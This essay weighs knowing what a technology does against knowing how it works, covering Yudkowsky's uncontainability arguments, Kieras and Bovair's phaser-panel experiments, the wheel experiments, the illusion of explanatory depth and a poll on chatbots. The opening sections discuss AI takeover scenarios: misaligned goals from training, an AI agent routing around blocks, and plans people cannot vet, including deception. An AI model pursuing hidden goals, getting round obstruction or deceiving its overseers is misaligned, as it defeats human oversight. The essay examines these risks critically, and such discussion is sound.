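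Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, claims that people can predict how a contest with such a system would end even though they cannot predict its moves. His example, in a podcast interview published as *Full Transcript*, is the chess program Stockfish. Anyone who could predict its every move would have to play at least as well as it does, but Yudkowsky can predict that it will beat him because he knows its goal is to win. Predicting a system's behavior from its goals is what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and it gives a kind of functional understanding without any knowledge of how the program works.

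Other writers use time-travel stories to argue that people could not understand a very advanced AI. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, the blogger Tim Urban imagined bringing George Washington from 1750 to the present. Urban thought Washington might die of shock at the cars, the aircraft and the "magical wizard rectangle" in Urban's pocket. He thought Leonardo da Vinci would have survived a similar journey from 1500 to 1750, and that only someone from before the invention of farming would have found 1750 so overwhelming. He concluded that progress has become much faster, and that an AI far more intelligent than people might do things people could not understand even afterwards, just as nobody could explain to a chimpanzee how to build a skyscraper.

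Washington's shock at rapid progress does not support Urban's pessimistic conclusion about advanced AI. Washington would be astonished by a smartphone, but he could understand it well enough to use it. Urban describes it as opening a map that shows where its owner is, and Washington, who worked as a surveyor in his youth, would have seen the value of that immediately. With patience, he could also have learned something about how it works. The chimpanzee in Urban's argument cannot follow even the simple description, because it lacks language. The pessimistic conclusion therefore needs a further premise, that people would be to an advanced AI what chimpanzees are to people, rather than what Washington is to us.

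There are reasons to doubt the premise. People can write things down, divide a long explanation among specialists and build instruments to check it, and chimpanzees do none of these things. But an explanation that is possible in principle may be too long for anyone to follow in the time available. The practical result would then be much the same as if no explanation were possible, at least for someone who had to decide soon.

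### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

People need not be as limited as chimpanzees to miss a good solution. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) considers how someone in the eleventh century might try to cool a house. They could see why it would help to bring cold water from a river and run it over nearby surfaces. But if a visitor from our time showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without explaining the machine or running one, they would not recognise it as a good solution.

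An air conditioner uses the same loop as a refrigerator, but takes heat from a room instead of a food compartment. An eleventh-century smith could study a drawing of the pump, the pipes and the narrow valve, and learn exactly how they join. But he would not know that compressing a vapour heats it, or that a liquid boils at a lower temperature when the pressure falls. He would see a device that pushes fluid round in a circle, and would have no idea why it should cool the room.

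Yudkowsky calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can do. It is *strongly* uncontainable if it also knows facts that they do not, and can use them in plans that nobody else would recognise in advance as likely to succeed. Both terms are relative to a domain. A beginner cannot imagine every move a strong chess program might make, but can be confident that it will not knock over the board. A person who knows the basic strategies of noughts and crosses can always draw, even against a perfect player. Yudkowsky warns that such limits hold only if the system cannot act outside the game, and the real world is a much larger domain.

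Readers can easily overlook the condition that nobody runs the air conditioner. If someone ran it, everyone in the room would feel the cold air and know what the device was for. People of the eleventh century would fail to invent it or judge the plan from the drawing, but they would have little trouble understanding the result.

This removes much of the conflict between the two uses of time-travel stories, because they concern different tasks. Someone who wants the public to understand what an AI could do, such as copying itself to other computers, needs only to describe the result. Someone who has to approve an AI's plan before the AI carries it out is in the smith's position if the plan relies on a fact that people do not know. That person cannot safely test the plan by trying it, as they could with a plan for cooling a house, because it might be catastrophic.

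The example also leaves out how the designer discovered the missing law. *Cognitive uncontainability* compares the eleventh century with the twenty-first, which had nine hundred more years of experiments to draw on. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* disputes a similar idea, that a very intelligent AI could design microscopic self-copying machines that work on the first attempt. Some of the necessary experiments would test how the physical world works, so thought could not replace them. The AI would need good laboratories, prototypes and detailed reports of how the prototypes failed. The essay considers the counterargument that engineers can already build some complex electronic products from a blueprint and have them work the first time, but those engineers rely on physics that other people have already tested.

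If the objection is correct, people would have a chance to notice the experiments, but they might still not understand them. An eleventh-century villager could have watched years of work with pumps and vapours without guessing that the aim was to cool a bedroom. The objection also doesn't apply to plans that need no new physics, such as persuading or deceiving people.

### Where the comparison with a smartphone fails

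Someone explaining a smartphone to a listener in 1926 can accurately describe a device they have seen. Nobody has seen the future AI systems that people disagree about, so anyone who describes them is forecasting, as Forster and Tesla were. Such a forecast may prove as accurate as the prediction of a pocket telephone or as mistaken as the prediction of aircraft that fly without fuel.

People can forecast that Stockfish will win without knowing the details because they have seen it win many games and because its programmers gave it the aim of winning. Neither is true of a system that does not exist. A more persuasive argument for forecasting AI is that forecasters can study today's systems, much as Tesla could study the radio equipment of his day. That should help them predict what future systems will do. But Tesla's familiarity with radio did not help him foresee what nations would do with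 it, and AI's effects on society are not obviously easier to forecast.

Explaining a smartphone also relies on engineers who together know how it works. Weber's passenger could be comfortable not knowing how the motor worked because a physicist could have told him. But the developers of a language model may be unable to explain one of its answers. In that case, the belief that one could learn the explanation at any time is wrong, or at best a hope about future research.

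One reply is that knowing what a technology does can be useful even if nobody knows how it works. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before Louis Pasteur and others established in the nineteenth century that living yeast ferments it. They learned from experience which methods worked, but when a batch went sour they could not explain why and could find a remedy only by trial and error. Their example supports using AI systems that nobody can explain, as long as mistakes are about as serious as a spoiled barrel of beer.

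Another difference is that people designed the smartphone for particular purposes, so Dennett's design stance works well for it. Developers also have purposes in mind when they train AI systems, but according to Yudkowsky they do not know how to make a system adopt them. In *Full Transcript* he compares training with evolution, which selected humans only for leaving more copies of their genes. For most of their history, people did not know what genes were. Their appetites helped them reproduce in the conditions in which they evolved, but in new conditions they eat ice cream and use condoms. Yudkowsky argues that no law of physics or mathematics makes an intelligent system want what its training rewarded.

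The comparison shows that selection for one result can produce desires for something else. It is less clear whether AI training is similar enough to evolution for this to be the usual outcome. Evolution has no foresight, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, while developers choose the training examples, test the system and retrain it when they dislike what they see. He still thinks AI training may produce worse results than evolution did, but he presents this more as something he expects than something he has shown. One could also object that people could not predict every use of a smartphone from its design either, since engineers did not set out to give the police a record of a suspect's movements. But the police chose that use, and the phone did not acquire an aim of its own.

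A smartphone does not pursue goals. When its battery runs low, it displays a warning but does not look for a charger. An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and may try another route if somebody blocks the first, so the outcome it will reach is easier to predict than the steps it will take. Functional understanding is therefore more useful if people know the agent's goal, and much less reliable if they have it wrong.

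Yudkowsky predicts Stockfish's victory from its goal, but says he does not know what goals an advanced AI would have. He argues that the details hardly matter, because whatever the system valued, it could probably get more of it by using the atoms in people and their farms for something else. That follows if the system's goals are open-ended, so that more is always better, and give no weight to human survival. An AI with a limited task, or with even a modest concern for people, might have no reason to do this. The disagreement is therefore partly about which goals training tends to produce, and a comparison with a smartphone, which has no goals, cannot settle it.

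Developers are already building AI agents, although some people argue that they could instead build tools that answer questions and leave the decisions to users. A system without goals can be dangerous too. In Forster's story, the Mending Apparatus repairs the hole through which Kuno escaped. It also sweeps up everything it can move in the hollow outside, including Kuno, and kills a woman who comes to help him. A series of ordinary faults that nobody remembers how to repair later destroys the characters' civilisation, although they speak of the Machine as having wishes.

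## Experiments on using and improving devices with and without knowing how they work

Forster assumed that people who know only how to use a machine will be helpless when it breaks. Psychologists can test a small version of this claim by teaching volunteers to operate a device and explaining how it works to only half of them.

### A control panel for an imaginary weapon

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, started from two intuitions that they considered equally strong. One is that knowing how a device works must greatly help people operate it, and the other is that it hardly helps at all. The telephone supports the second, since few people in 1983 could have explained the telephone network, but almost everybody could make a call and, with a little instruction, dial another continent. Some large manufacturers of word processors had apparently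 reached the same conclusion and left the inner workings out of their manuals. Their customers learned to use the machines, but many of the customers' mistakes seemed to come from not knowing what happened inside.

To test the two intuitions, the psychologists used a panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four lights. The operator had to make one of the lights flash. The only thing behind the panel was a computer that controlled the lights. Twenty people learned to operate the panel by rote. Another twenty, the model group, were first told that it controlled the phasers, a kind of ray gun, on the starship in the television series *Star Trek*.

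According to the explanation, power flows from the ship to an energy booster, which raises it to the level the phasers need. It then flows to a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's button fires the phasers and makes the last light flash. The other three lights show whether the ship's power is on and whether the booster and the main accumulator are working. The secondary accumulator has no light. The model group also had a diagram of these connections, and had to answer 12 questions correctly before moving on. This gave them mechanistic understanding of the panel but not of its parts, since they learned nothing about how a booster raises power or how an accumulator stores it.

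Both groups then practised the same ten procedures until they could perform each one correctly three times in a row. Two procedures were for normal conditions, one for each accumulator. The other eight were for malfunctions and ended with the operator either firing from the other accumulator or reporting that the device could not work. Kieras and Bovair tested everyone immediately, tested them again after asking them to look for shortcuts, and repeated the test about a week later.

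| Measure | Model group | Rote group |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn a procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts taken after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Average time to carry out a taught procedure | 16.8 seconds | 20.1 seconds |

Kieras and Bovair describe the typical improvement as 20%. However, learning the explanation took an average of 19 minutes and saved just under 13 minutes of practice, so anyone who needed only the ten procedures, and only that day, would have finished sooner without it. Most of the saving came from three procedures: the very first, and the first in which each accumulator failed. People who had seen the diagram could easily see why they should try the other accumulator when one failed, whereas the rote group had to memorise an arbitrary string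 of steps, which took them two to three times as long.

Four of the procedures deliberately included unnecessary steps. For example, the phasers cannot fire if the booster's light stays off when the power comes on, but the taught procedure still had the operator set the selector and press the button before reporting the fault. When Kieras and Bovair asked for shortcuts, the model group found many and stayed about 80% correct. The rote group found few, and their accuracy fell from 70% to about 60%, probably because they could not tell which steps were safe to leave out.

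Failing to press the firing button at all made up 28% of the model group's errors, compared with 5% of the rote group's. The people in the model group seem to have concluded from the lights that the phasers could not fire. Pressing the button would have shown them that they were wrong.

### Working out a fault that nobody taught

Four components could fail: the booster, the two accumulators and the phaser bank. Each either works or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible states. The operator could receive a command to fire from either accumulator, so there were 32 situations, of which the training covered ten. Anyone with the diagram can work out the other 22 by following the power from the ship to the phaser bank and checking whether every component on the route works. Doing this for all 16 states shows that many of them look the same from outside:

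| What has failed | Number of states | Booster light | Main accumulator light | Fires from main? | Fires from secondary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | On | On | Yes | Yes |
| Main accumulator only | 1 | On | Off | No | Yes |
| Secondary accumulator only | 1 | On | On | Yes | No |
| Main accumulator, plus the secondary, the phaser bank or both | 3 | On | Off | No | No |
| Phaser bank, with or without the secondary accumulator | 2 | On | On | No | No |
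| Booster, with or without anything else | 8 | Off | Off | No | No |

An operator can therefore tell apart only six conditions, or twelve counting the two commands separately, and the ten procedures cover ten of those twelve. One of the remaining two is trivial, because if the command is to fire from the main accumulator and only the secondary has failed, the phasers fire as usual and the operator doesn't notice the failure.

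In the more interesting case, the operator is told to fire from the secondary accumulator when only the main one has failed. The operator turns on the power and sees the booster's light come on and the main accumulator's light stay off. In training, this command had appeared with these lights only when both accumulators were dead, and the procedure ended in a fault report. The diagram shows that power can reach the phaser bank through the secondary accumulator without passing through the main one, so firing may still work. The operator can't tell in advance, because the secondary accumulator has no light to show its condition. The operator should therefore set the selector to the secondary accumulator, press its button, and report a fault only if nothing happens.

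Someone who had memorised the steps and followed them exactly would succeed here too, because the procedure for two dead accumulators also begins with pressing the button. They would go wrong only if they tried to save time by assuming the missing light meant total failure. On a device this small, memorised procedures work in nearly every case if the operator doesn't improvise.

People do not always draw the conclusions that a diagram allows. If only the phaser bank has failed and the command is to fire from the main accumulator, both lights come on but pressing the button does nothing. The main accumulator is evidently working, so the fault must be in the phaser bank, and switching to the secondary accumulator cannot help. About 80% of the model group tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. Participants had apparently merged the malfunction procedures into a single rule: try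 the other accumulator before giving up. The rule wastes only a few seconds on this panel, but on other equipment a second attempt could cause damage.

### Finding the procedures without instruction

Kieras and Bovair tested people's memory only on situations covered in the training, so those results show that an explanation helps people learn and remember procedures, but not that it helps them devise new ones. To test that, they ran a smaller study in which ten people received no procedures. Only five of them got the explanation, and all ten thought aloud while trying to make the light flash.

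The five participants with the explanation all fired from the main accumulator first, taking an average of 7.4 actions when the minimum is seven. One took nine because he first pressed the button with the power off to see whether the accumulators still held a charge. Four of the five without the explanation came across the secondary accumulator first. They needed an average of 26 actions to fire from it, although it can be done in five.

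When the experimenters introduced malfunctions, people without the explanation averaged 23 actions per situation on their first run, compared with nine for people who had it. The group without the explanation worked through the controls from left to right or tried combinations in turn. Some suspected that the device worked only on every other attempt, or that the experimenters were changing the rules, and one wanted to throw it out of the window. People with the explanation were more likely to say that an accumulator was getting no power from the booster.

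By their third run, however, the people without an explanation needed only about eight actions, as few as the others. They had found equally good procedures by trial and error, but with more effort and annoyance.

### Which parts of the explanation help

The model group might have done better simply because firing phasers is more fun than making a light flash. The journal version of the study (Kieras and Bovair, 1984) briefly reports an experiment on this, and *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) describes it in full. Thirty people tried to work out what to do in ten situations without being taught any procedures. Some had the original explanation, some had none, and others learned the same connections without the story, in neutral terms such as "pulser" for the phaser bank.

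A last group had the story without the connections. They read several pages about antimatter, dilithium crystals and a doughnut-shaped vessel in which rings of "energons" circulate, but did not learn which control affected which component. Kieras counted how many actions people took in each situation, on average:

| | Without the story | With the story |
|---|---|---|
| Did not learn how the controls relate to the components | 24.3 | 17.7 |
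| Learned how the controls relate to the components | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections helped a lot, and the story made no difference to people who knew them. The story seemed to help people who didn't know the connections, but the effect was not statistically significant. Those two groups had only five people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The physics in the story was invented, but a true account of how capacitors store charge would probably have been just as useless to someone who needed to know which button to press.

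Kieras then wrote a computer program that used only a description of the connections and some general rules for following the flow of power. It could work out the operating procedures, and it predicted reasonably well where people would pause between actions. The connections are therefore enough to solve the problem, whether or not people solve it the same way.

Kieras and Bovair conclude that an explanation helps if the user can infer from it what to do, even if it is very superficial and incomplete. It needs to cover only the mechanisms involved in what the user is trying to achieve. This conclusion is useful because it gives teachers a test for each fact they might include. By this test, a crane driver should learn how sling angle affects the load but doesn't need to learn the chemistry of the steel.

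It also explains why people can use a telephone without knowing how it works. Making a call takes few steps, and the telephone makes them obvious, so the caller has nothing to infer. Kieras and Bovair expect knowing how a device works to matter when remembered procedures are not enough, such as when people look for a fault, keep a damaged device running, use a device for a new purpose or return to one after a long time. They also warn that people who misremember an explanation may do worse than if they had never heard it.

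In *How Experts and Nonexperts Operate Electronic Equipment from Instructions*, Kieras, Tibbits and Bovair found little evidence that people carry practised routines for operating equipment in their heads. When people operated equipment without consulting the instructions, their actions matched stereotyped sequences only weakly. This suggests that even experts work out what to do with everyday devices as they go along. It casts doubt on the suspicion that experts rarely think about how a device works because they have practised procedures for almost every situation.

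The form of an explanation matters as well as its content. In 1993 the psychologists Peter Bibby and Stephen Payne gave people different but equivalent instructions for a device, and found that different instructions made different tasks easier. The phaser panel shows how this can happen. The diagram and the table of failures above contain much the same facts about faults, but somebody who wants to know what has failed can look up the lights in the table, while using the diagram would mean tracing the power from part to part. The diagram would be more useful for inventing a new procedure.

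### Improving a wheel without understanding it better

Some researchers on cultural evolution argue that people need little knowledge of how a technology works, even to improve it. In their view, people developed bows and kayaks this way over many generations, by keeping whatever worked. Others think such inventions needed people who could reason about cause and effect.

Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment that the French scientist Maxime Derex and his colleagues published in 2019. The experiment had 14 chains of five students, with each student representing a generation. Each student had five attempts to make a wheel roll faster down a sloping track about a metre long by sliding a weight along each of the wheel's four spokes. Before starting, every student after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last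 two arrangements and their speeds.

Two things determine how fast the wheel goes. The first is its moment of inertia, or how hard it is to set spinning, which is lower when the weights are close to the axle. The second is the position of its centre of mass. Putting more weight at the top and on the downhill side moves the centre of mass off the axle, so gravity helps to turn the wheel at the start. But moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin, so the best wheel is a compromise between the two.

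The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. After their attempts, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth about 4.5. Guessing among the three possible answers would give an average of 3.3, so the students understood something about the wheel. But those who inherited a good wheel understood no more than those who had started from nothing.

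In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Many of the theories covered only one of the two principles, for example by recommending balanced weights close to the axle. Students who received that advice mostly built balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on questions about inertia, and worse on questions about the centre of mass. "They get stuck with a partially correct solution," Derex told Scientific American. The theory limited what they tried and therefore what they could discover.

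Olivier Morin, then at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, praised the experiment but disputed its implications. He pointed out that an imperfect understanding of cause and effect is still understanding, and that the students had avoided arrangements that would obviously have made the wheel worse. Each of the four weights had 12 possible positions, so there were 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements, and a chain had only 25 attempts. Students who chose at random would have needed a good deal of luck to come so close to the maximum so often, which supports Morin's point. Derex and his colleagues accept that intelligence plays some part. Their experiment is stronger evidence that a technology can improve when people's understanding of it does not than that it can improve with no understanding at all.

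Even the narrower claim depends on how understanding is measured. In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021) repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase along with speed. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, a member of the team argues that the original test was flawed because one of the three possible answers to each question, that the two wheels would be equally fast, was never correct. Students who expected each answer to be right about equally often would have chosen it for about a third of the questions and got all of those wrong.

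That would limit such students to six or seven correct answers out of ten, however well they understood the wheel. This limit could have hidden part of an improvement, though scores still had room to rise from 4.6. The team replaced the test with two 24-question tests that did not offer this answer, and added a control group who had never seen the wheel.

Osiurak and colleagues take their result as evidence that people's ability to reason about physical objects is important for technological progress. But speed and understanding rose together, which does not establish which caused the other. Students may have built faster wheels because they understood more, or learned more because their predecessors had given them faster wheels to look at. Either way, the new experiment did not reproduce the most striking finding of the original, that understanding stayed flat.

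Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the wheel experiment a third time, with 90 people in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). The wheels again improved, and in all three versions the fourth generation came close to the maximum speed. New participants often did slightly worse on their first attempt than the person before them, apparently because they wanted to try their own ideas before using what they had inherited. Högberg and colleagues argue that the experiment measures only what people do, not the thinking behind it. A student might choose the right wheel from a pair because she understands inertia, or because it resembles one that did well a few minutes earlier.

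### From four components to a large system

These experiments can show that a particular piece of knowledge makes a difference, because the experimenters decide who receives it. Showing this outside a laboratory is almost impossible, because people who know how a machine works usually also have more practice with it. However, both the usefulness of an explanation and the effort it requires are different for larger systems.

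The phaser panel has four components and 16 states. With ten components it would have 1,024 states, and with thirty, over a billion. Nobody could write a procedure for each state, or count on most states to look alike from outside, so operators of a large plant have more need to reason from the mechanism. But that mechanism is also much harder to learn. Participants took 19 minutes to master four boxes and their connections, and Kieras and Bovair warn that the workings of a very complex system may be so complicated that learning them gives no advantage. They did not vary the number of components, so their results don't show at what size the effort of learning the mechanism outweighs the benefit.

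The panel was also unusually predictable, because each component either worked or failed completely and the lights were always right. Kieras and Bovair counted it as a mistake when participants suspected the lights, but that suspicion would be sensible in a power station. Real components can partly fail, or damage one another when they fail, and a diagram that leaves this out may make an operator confident in a wrong conclusion. The evidence on this risk comes mainly from accidents.

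The success of the wheel depended on conditions that large systems often lack. Each run took about half a minute and produced an exact speed, and the worst that could happen was that the wheel didn't move. People can keep what works and discard the rest only if they quickly find out which is which and survive the failures. Robert Boyd, one of Derex's co-authors, thinks complexity strengthens the case for gradual improvement. He cites an earlier computer experiment in which people who could learn from others outperformed those working alone, by a wider margin as the task became more complicated. But that experiment tested the effect of having access to other people's work, not the effect of knowing how a mechanism works.

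Improving a device is also different from predicting when it will fail. Experimenters released every wheel from the same position, and an unbalanced wheel benefits from having its extra weight at the top and on the downhill side. If someone gave the wheel half a turn before letting go, the same weight would resist the motion, and the wheel might not start. A student could have predicted this by knowing why the wheel was fast, but not from the recorded speeds.

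## What people know about how technology works, and what they think they know

Kieras and Bovair chose which volunteers would learn how the phaser panel worked. Outside a laboratory, people have to judge for themselves whether they understand a machine, and most overestimate how well they do. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Waytz (2017) imagines asking a hundred people whether they understand how a refrigerator works. He expects most to say yes, then stammer or fall silent when asked to explain it step by step.

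### How psychologists measured the illusion

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil ran a controlled version of this exercise in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, both describe the procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (expert understanding), with worked examples.
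2. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a detailed explanation of how four of the items work, in which each step had to cause the next, and rated their understanding of those four again.
4. They answered a question about each of the four that required knowledge of the mechanism, and gave a third rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and, in the light of it, rated how well they had understood the item beforehand.
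6. They rated how well they understood it now.

Participants rated themselves lower after trying to explain the items. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later calculation, based on two of the original studies, in which the drop was 0.49 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of the first ratings would have been higher than the average later rating.

Rozenblit and Keil also had people rate their knowledge of national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. Ratings dropped much less for facts and plots than for devices, and did not drop for procedures, so general overconfidence cannot explain the drop for devices. In *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, Mills and Keil (2004) likewise report that adults judge these other kinds of knowledge much more accurately. They also found the illusion about devices in American second and fourth graders.

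Knowing how to cook pasta is close to functional understanding, since it consists of knowing what to do and what will happen. The comparison suggests that people are fairly good judges of whether they can use a device and poor judges of whether they can explain it. One likely reason is that explanations are harder to check. People can test whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to recall it, and those who have cooked pasta remember doing so, but few have ever had to explain how a zip works. They also may not know when an explanation is finished, because every mechanism has others inside it.

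Writing an explanation is hard and may leave people underrating what they know, so a fall in self-ratings does not prove that the earlier ratings were too high. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz considered whether participants know more than they manage to write down. They asked some students to think of objects similar to the one they were about to explain and describe the similarities and differences, hoping this would help them recall more about how it worked. These students' explanations were just as shallow as the others', and their ratings fell further.

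Direct tests of knowledge give similar results. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* cites an experiment in which most people, including many experts, could not correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty*, over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only 41% then chose the accepted definition and explanation from three options for each. Recognising a correct explanation is easier than producing one, so probably even fewer could have explained it themselves.

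### Mistaking what a thing does for how it works

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that part of the illusion came from the wording. Rozenblit and Keil had asked people how well they understood each item, and a participant could take that as a question about what a zip is for. When later asked to explain the zip, the participant would think about how it works, and their rating would fall because they were now rating a different kind of understanding.

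To test this, Silk-Eglit and Kurtz told some of their 83 students to rate only how well they understood each object's physical and mechanical workings. With that instruction, the illusion disappeared for a hand-operated air pump and shrank for a zip. This is a small experiment with two objects, but it supports Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld's suggestion that people mistake knowing what an object does for knowing how it works.

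The wording was less misleading than it sounds, because the original participants had already read a detailed mechanical explanation as an example of deep understanding. That gave them a good idea of what the scale measured. If they still thought about function, they were misjudging their own understanding as well as misreading the question.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reports two experiments without any such example. In the first, 329 students saw photographs of 41 devices and rated how well they understood how each one works, again on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.37 among students who saw the devices whole and 4.22 among those who saw them opened up or taken apart. The difference held for every device except the spray bottle, where the ratings were nearly equal.

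The photographs may have lowered the ratings by showing people parts they did not recognise. The second experiment therefore used no pictures. Its 381 students rated the same devices, and two of the three groups also judged a true-or-false statement alongside each device. One group judged statements about function, for example that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. The other judged statements about mechanism, for example that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. None of the statements were about the devices the students rated.

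| Group | Average rating of own understanding (1–7) |
|---|---|
| Statements about mechanism | 4.84 |
| Statements about function | 5.10 |
| No statements | 5.11 |

The last two groups gave almost identical ratings, which suggests that people think about function unless prompted otherwise. But the effect of the mechanism statements was only about a quarter of a point, and those statements were also harder, so some students may have rated themselves lower because a difficult quiz had made them less confident.

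Confusing what a device does with how it works cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose to mistake for a mechanism. The illusion seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

People also seem to become more confident in their own understanding because of what others know. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* reviews research in which people rated their understanding of a phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understand it, and when they had access to the internet. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the ease of putting questions to an AI may strengthen this illusion of understanding. This evidence suggests that Weber's tram passenger, who was sure he could find out how the motor worked, may have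 been inclined to believe he already knew.

It is less clear whether people overestimate how well they know things they feel they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor's earlier studies found that they do, but their 2024 experiment, in which 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, did not. Another study that Gaviria and Corredor cite found that graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works.

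Keil argues in *Folkscience* (2003) that people with shallow understanding still have rough frameworks of expectations about how things work, and some ability to judge which experts to rely on. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), he adds that professional scientists' understanding may be similarly shallow, and that science succeeds anyway. A refrigerator owner who wrongly believes she could explain the compressor is worse off only if the refrigerator breaks and her belief stops her from calling someone who understands it.

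### What happens when people notice the gap

In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate how well they understood six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell for the device people had explained and for the other five. The researchers had doubted the usual account of such experiments, that trying to explain a zip reveals gaps only in a person's knowledge of zips.

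That experiment had no comparison group, and people often give lower ratings the second time they answer a question, whatever happens in between. In their next two experiments, Meyers and colleagues therefore added a group who copied out a passage of text instead of explaining anything. Explaining one thing again lowered people's ratings of their knowledge of other things, even unrelated ones. People who had tried to explain how a zip works, for instance, reported knowing less about how snow forms.

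Someone who has just failed to explain how a zip works may reasonably wonder what else they cannot explain. Or they may conclude only that a 7 on the scale means more than they had thought. Their ratings would fall in either case, but only in the first would they have learned something about the limits of their knowledge.

Researchers have hoped that this loss of confidence might make people less dogmatic. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked participants to explain, step by step, how political policies would produce their effects. Participants then rated their understanding lower and took less extreme positions. Listing reasons for supporting a policy did not lower their ratings in the same way. The result was attractive to anyone worried about polarised debates over technology, because it seemed that asking people to explain a policy could moderate their views without an argument.

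Later studies have not consistently replicated the moderating effect, according to *Revealing the Illusion of Explanatory Depth Can Hinder Persuasion*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis by Humiston (2023). An experiment in 2022 found more moderate opinions only on some issues. The fall in self-rated understanding is better supported, and Humiston reproduced it with a much larger sample than earlier researchers had used.

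Humiston then tested a different idea, that people who had discovered their ignorance would be easier to persuade. Some participants tried to explain a policy in detail before reading a persuasive argument about it, and others only read the argument. Contrary to the prediction, those who had tried to explain the policy changed their position less.

An earlier experiment by Meyers and colleagues seems to contradict this. They asked people for their opinion on an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then told them what most professional economists, or most of the public, thought. Participants who had first tried to explain the issue moved further towards the economists than towards the public. So did those who had first tried to explain something irrelevant, such as how a helicopter takes off.

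The two results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of influence. People who have just found out how little they know could sensibly give more weight to a consensus of specialists and less to a single argument they now doubt they can assess. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and Humiston's finding comes from one experiment. But there is little evidence that first showing an audience that they do not understand AI helps to win them over.

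### What Americans think a chatbot is doing

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 US adults about AI. About 30% used chatbots at least sometimes, and 42% had never used one. The institute focused its published analysis on attitudes but also released the full dataset. Mishra (2026) used it in *How do people think AI works?* to calculate how many people had answered the knowledge questions correctly.

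| Question | Answer scored as correct | Chose it | Most popular wrong answer | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What do chatbots do? | Write and answer questions with text | 86% | Play video games, or control robots | 5% each |
| How did AI learn to write? | It read huge amounts of text | 39% | Programmers wrote down rules | 33% |
| What is it doing when it answers? | Guessing what words should come next | 28% | Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
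| What does "hallucination" mean? | The AI makes things up | 51% | It creates images in its mind | 21% |

These figures fit the pattern from the laboratory, since nearly everyone knew the function and far fewer knew the mechanism. But the choice of wrong answers explains part of the gap. The question about function included playing video games as a wrong answer, and hardly anyone who has heard of chatbots thinks that is their main job. The question about mechanism included "looking up the exact answer in a database", which is a sensible guess for anyone who has used a search engine. If the question about function had offered "find reliable sources and quote them", the score might have been well below 86%.

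The 28% also needs care because people choosing at random among the four answers would have been right 25% of the time. But they were evidently not choosing at random, since only 6% chose the answer that a human being writes each reply. Another 21% thought that the chatbot follows a script of prewritten responses. The database answer attracted people who might otherwise have guessed correctly, which makes it more likely that many of them think the chatbot works in roughly that way.

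Some people believe that programmers gave AI systems rules for how to write, a reasonable assumption to carry over from ordinary software. Older respondents were more likely to believe this. Members of Generation Z, college graduates and frequent users of AI were the most likely to know that the systems learn from text.

Frequent use did not help with the question about how a chatbot produces an answer, which 27% of regular users got right. This fits Kieras and Bovair's observation that people can use a telephone for years without having to infer anything about its insides. However, the poll cannot detect small differences. Its margin of error is 3.2 percentage points for the whole sample and about six for regular users, if they are the roughly 30% who use chatbots at least sometimes. Regular users could therefore know slightly more or slightly less than other people. The same caution applies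 to the question about hallucination, which 52% of non-users and 49% of users answered correctly.

### Whether the scoring is fair

By the time of the poll, several popular chatbots could search the web. When one does, its software sends a query to a search engine and adds text from the resulting pages to the language model's input. The model then writes its answer by predicting one piece of text after another, as it would without the search. A respondent who had watched a chatbot search for a news story and list its sources had some reason to say it was looking up the answer.

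That answer is still wrong in an important way, because even after a search, a chatbot does not normally retrieve a finished answer. The model writes new text, which may misreport the page it came from. But the answer scored as correct is also incomplete, because it leaves out the search and the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The two answers partly describe different levels, since the whole product searches, while the model inside it predicts text. Someone who knew both facts would have had to guess which one the pollsters wanted.

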